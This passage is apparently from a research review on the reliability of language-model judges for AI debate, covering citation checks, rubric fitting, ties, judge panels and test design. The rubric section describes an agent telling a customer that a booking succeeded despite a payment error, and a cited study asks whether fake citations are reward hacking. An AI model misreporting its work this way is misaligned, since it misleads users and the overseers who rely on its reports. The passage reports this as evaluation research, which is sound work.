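| Detailed instructions, including writing its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

The better prompt achieved most of the gain without any searching. The tool both splits the answer and searches, so the experiment doesn't show how much each step contributed.

Splitting an answer into separate statements keeps fluent prose from hiding a false one, but it can also hide a bad inference, such as A's inference from the register entry that the bridge is standing today. The judge still needs to check separately whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

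A search tool doesn't make a model good at checking references, either. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search classified 100 references, half of them invalid. They averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE had the highest accuracy, 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all 50 invalid ones.

Asking a judge more specific questions may make it more dependable. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) used one prompt to check whether a reference exists and another to check its authors, year and other details. Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine of ten non-existent references and missed one whose title resembled that of a real publication. Ten is a very small sample, and the model is probably better than most of those in *GhostCite*.

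It is hard to decide whether a source supports the exact claim, even when the source is real and the judge knows which one it is, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found for legal citations.

An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can make a judge perform worse than having no record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a newer document has replaced a cited one. With a correct record of replacements, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of those replacements than they did from the texts alone. A truthful note that the record listed no replacement didn't prevent this. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete mostly prevented it for three of the four judges, but their false alarms returned. A debate judge could similarly conclude that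 a genuine local history doesn't exist because a search didn't find it.

### Fitting the rubric to known outcomes

Developers usually write a judge's rubric by hand and hope that it rewards the right things. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the rubric from cases with known outcomes. Its method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and has a judge apply it to records of AI agents at work. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the outcomes of a second set of cases, and the researchers test that version on a third set.

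On customer-service tasks, the fitted rubric has five criteria, including whether the agent actually fulfilled the request. In one case, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The agent passed under the general rubric but failed under the fitted one.

Fitting the rubric is a promising method, but this test is weak evidence for it. Out of 52 failed attempts, the judge wrongly passed nine with the general rubric and six with the fitted one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The judge's verdicts differed between the two rubrics on only three cases in the whole test. If the rubrics were equally good, all three differences would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time by chance. With either rubric, the judge recognised only two of the ten successful attempts.

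For debates, the hard part is choosing which outcome to fit the rubric to. If developers fit it to whether the final answer was correct, they will treat a high grade for B's well-supported argument as a mistake and revise the rubric to prevent it. To get a judge that grades reasoning, they need experts to label the reasoning, which is expensive.

### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge that has to pick a winner will guess when it can't tell the arguments apart. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral prompt with a stricter one on 102 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. Both prompts allowed ties.

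| Judge and prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

(One of Qwen2.5's strict verdicts was unreadable.)

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 gave 19 fewer wrong verdicts but also 48 fewer right ones. If the unreadable verdict counts as a tie, that makes 67 more ties, so the strict prompt is better only if a tie does less than 19/67, or 28%, of the harm of a wrong verdict. That could be true if a tie just sends the debate into another round. With Qwen3.6, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong verdicts, so it was worse regardless of how harmful a tie is.

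### How many judges is a panel worth?

Averaging several judges reduces random error, but only as far as their errors are independent. If n judges make errors of the same typical size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r at 0, three judges count as three. With r at 0.7 they are worth

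3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25.

Adding more judges hardly helps when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.7, because a panel of any size is then equivalent to fewer than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, independent judges. A constant bias that the judges share doesn't show up in r, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven families. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a debate judge does when it grades a step of reasoning. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of the panel's majority if the same nine judges made independent errors.

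| Task | Effective judges | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. But finding that judge requires an answer key, and the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so a panel is a reasonable choice when the best judge is unknown. Some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible, because the correct answer on the first three tasks is whatever most of 100 people chose.

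Using judges from different model families made their errors only slightly less correlated. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the pair with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, got better results from its panel. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual combination. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

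Asking the same model several times improves dependability the least. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from each judge on LLMBar, the set of answers designed to mislead. The correlation between errors in a judge's repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. Five votes at a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

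That example is a little odd, because independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong should lower the majority's accuracy, to about 43% with five votes. The rise amounts to eight of 419 comparisons and may be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that a formula using the measured correlation predicted the juries' accuracy to within about 1 point on average, while the formula for independent votes was typically off by 8 or 9. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

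MACI's agreement figure for its three judges can't be used as r, because r measures how similar the judges' errors are, and identifying those errors requires known answers or expert labels.

Disagreement within a panel is useful for deciding what a person should review. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. They were right on 90.9% of those items and 63.1% of the other 681. A person who reviewed every split decision would see 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to review 68% of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the workload should usually be lighter. The other 29 errors would never reach the reviewer, because all nine judges made them. A single reviewer will also sometimes disagree with the majority of 100 people.

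### Judges that debate one another

If debate improves answers, it might improve judging too. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge give a verdict on two answers, a critic attack the verdict, and the judge reconsider, for three rounds. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, or adding that most people prefer one.

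The verdicts became less stable during the debate. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict despite a swap in 82% of cases before the debate and 72% after one round, and the rate did not recover in two further rounds. Stability fell after the first round for all four kinds of change tested.

This doesn't prove that debate makes a judge more biased. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so some reversals may follow from that instruction. A debate also has more random steps than a single verdict, and the researchers didn't subtract the changes that repetition alone would cause. They measured consistency, not accuracy. Weak judges in Yang and colleagues' audit did become more accurate when they debated stronger ones, though the cause is uncertain.

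Judging worked better without argument, when several judges gave verdicts independently and another model, the meta-judge, read them all and wrote its own. With four verdicts to read, GPT-4o-mini's decision stayed the same after the order was swapped in 85% of cases on one dataset, up from 79% when it judged alone. But across all settings, consistency was about the same as a single judge's or slightly lower. The critic's bias also affects the judge. When Ma and colleagues used a critic modified to have no order bias, GPT-4o-mini became slightly more stable with each round.

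### A record instead of a score

*TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), a July 2026 paper by Emily Chang and Edward Chang, who also wrote CRIT, proposes replacing the single quality score with a structured record, a format also called TRACE. "Typed" means that the record includes the kind of claim, because a causal claim needs different support from a definition or a prediction. Part of a record for B's argument about the bridge might look like this:

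| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The town finished rebuilding the stone bridge in 1852 |
| Type | Factual |
| Evidence | A local history |
| Objections | None so far |
| Missing | An independent record of the rebuilding |
| Verdict | Deferred |
| Repair | Look for the builders' accounts |

This avoids several of CRIT's problems. An objection has its own field, so a program can't add it to the score as support. A missing source can be recorded as missing, whereas the 2023 prompt required a number. B would also learn what to look for.

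Programs that use the format may not store a conclusion or approve a plan without a record, and they must never treat an incomplete record as acceptance. Corrections become new entries, so the history stays visible. Two programs can act differently on the same verdict if more is at stake for one of them.

TRACE has no performance results yet, and Chang and Chang make no claim about how well it performs. They leave testing to a planned benchmark, which would compare their eight-stage procedure for writing records with a single call to a model. A language model would typically still fill in many of the fields, and if it doesn't notice that the 1852 date rests on a single book, it will leave the "missing" field empty. A record makes such an error easier to find later, but no less likely to occur.

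### Null tests and utility tests

The simplest test of a judge is to give it two identical texts. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference is an error, and the test needs no expert labels. Usami and colleagues call this false preference "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness.

Both Qwen judges in the table of ties showed no preference in any of the 102 pairs of identical texts under either prompt, though the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%. The type of text also matters. In an earlier test, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling these results would give a 67% error rate, which isn't accurate for either type of text.

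A judge that always declares a tie would pass the null test but be useless. Usami and colleagues therefore added a utility test, in which the judge has to pick the answer known to be better. To pass, a judge needed at least 75% accuracy even after allowing for sampling error. Both judges passed with the neutral prompt and failed with the strict one, although Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only half a percentage point.

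A judge can also pass overall but be weak in one area. On 485 further pairs, a third Qwen judge with the strict prompt agreed with the benchmark on 80% of verdicts and passed. It agreed on only 38% of the pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions.

The 75% threshold is a convention. It is more useful to work out how much harm each kind of error would do in the system that will use the verdict, as in the 28% calculation for ties. For example, ending a debate may require a more dependable judge than suggesting another round.

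### A test for a debate judge

No existing study tests both a debate judge's grades and the effect of its feedback. The following design would test both, using a few hundred questions with known answers.

The first part tests the judge's grades, starting with 100 arguments that experts consider sound and well sourced. Testers make several copies of each argument, with one change per copy, and the judge scores logic and evidence separately.

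| Change | Logic score should | Evidence score should |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| New wording, same content | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| A planted logical fault | Fall | Stay the same |
| An invented citation replaces a real one | Stay the same | Fall |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim replaces one that does | Stay the same | Fall |

The first two rows are null tests. If both scores fall in the other three rows, that suggests a halo effect. The judge should score each copy several times, each in a fresh conversation.

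The test's invented citations need to be convincing. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes one good type, which pairs a working link to a real paper with a different work's title or authors. The test also needs a rule for borderline cases. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real work with the wrong year as real, and a real title with another work's authors as invented. A person should confirm the labels, because that study's automatic checker agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample.

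At least three experts should then label the arguments without knowing which ones changed. They may find that a planted fault doesn't matter, or that a supposedly sound argument has a fault of its own.

The second part tests the feedback. Let the debaters answer 400 questions and save their first answers. Then continue each debate three times from the same saved point:

- with the judge's true feedback;
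- with shuffled feedback;
- with no feedback, only a request to answer again.

Shuffling scores means giving each argument another argument's score. A critique from another question would be obviously irrelevant, so a better control is an objection to a randomly chosen step of the same argument, with the same length and tone as the real critique. Everything else, including the opponent's messages in the first exchange, should be identical.

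Count repairs and corruptions separately. In the invented results below, one debater starts with 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones.

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoilt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 (15%) | 12 (5%) | +3 points |
| Shuffled | 40 (25%) | 48 (20%) | −2 points |
| True | 56 (35%) | 24 (10%) | +8 points |

The judge contributes 5 of the 8 points gained over the first answers. The other 3 come from simply answering again, so a comparison with the first answers alone would overstate the judge's effect. Shuffled feedback makes the results worse here, so the benefit comes from the content of the true feedback, not from the pressure to reconsider.

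Which debaters should get the feedback also depends on the repair and corruption rates. Compared with having the debater answer again, feedback repairs another 20% of wrong answers and corrupts another 5% of right ones. At those rates, it helps a debater that starts below 80% accuracy and harms one that starts above. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points for the true-feedback repair rate and 4 for its corruption rate, so detecting a small advantage would require a larger test.

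Researchers should tune prompts and thresholds on different questions from those in the final test. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw outputs and recording which verdicts the program couldn't read.

### Which results justify which use

A judge that only reports a grade after the debate needs the least testing, because its grade can't change the answer. It should still pass the null tests and agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. The German legal benchmark's test for replacing a human reviewer measures this agreement. If readers will treat the grade as a sign of who is right, the grade also has to predict the known answers.

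Using the score as a soft weight is justified if weighted answers are more accurate than equally weighted ones. The experimenter can check this on saved debates, where only questions on which the debaters still disagree can affect the result. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 400 questions, and the higher-scoring side is right on 60 of those and the lower-scoring side on 30. Following the score gets 60 right, while tossing a coin gets 45 on average, so using the score raises accuracy over all 400 questions by almost 4 percentage points.

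A filter needs stronger evidence, because the opponent never reads a rejected argument. If the judge rejects only 5% of sound arguments, 26% of debates with six sound arguments will lose at least one. The experimenter should run the debates with the filter, without it, and with a program that removes the same number of arguments at random. The filter is worth using if it beats both alternatives and seldom rejects arguments that the experts call sound.

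A judge's critiques are worth using only if they pass the three-way comparison, in which debaters must do better with the true feedback than with either shuffled feedback or a second attempt without feedback. The test has to use the same debaters that will receive the critiques in practice. A judge whose scores are too erratic for filtering could still pass, because an objection can be right even when its score is wrong.
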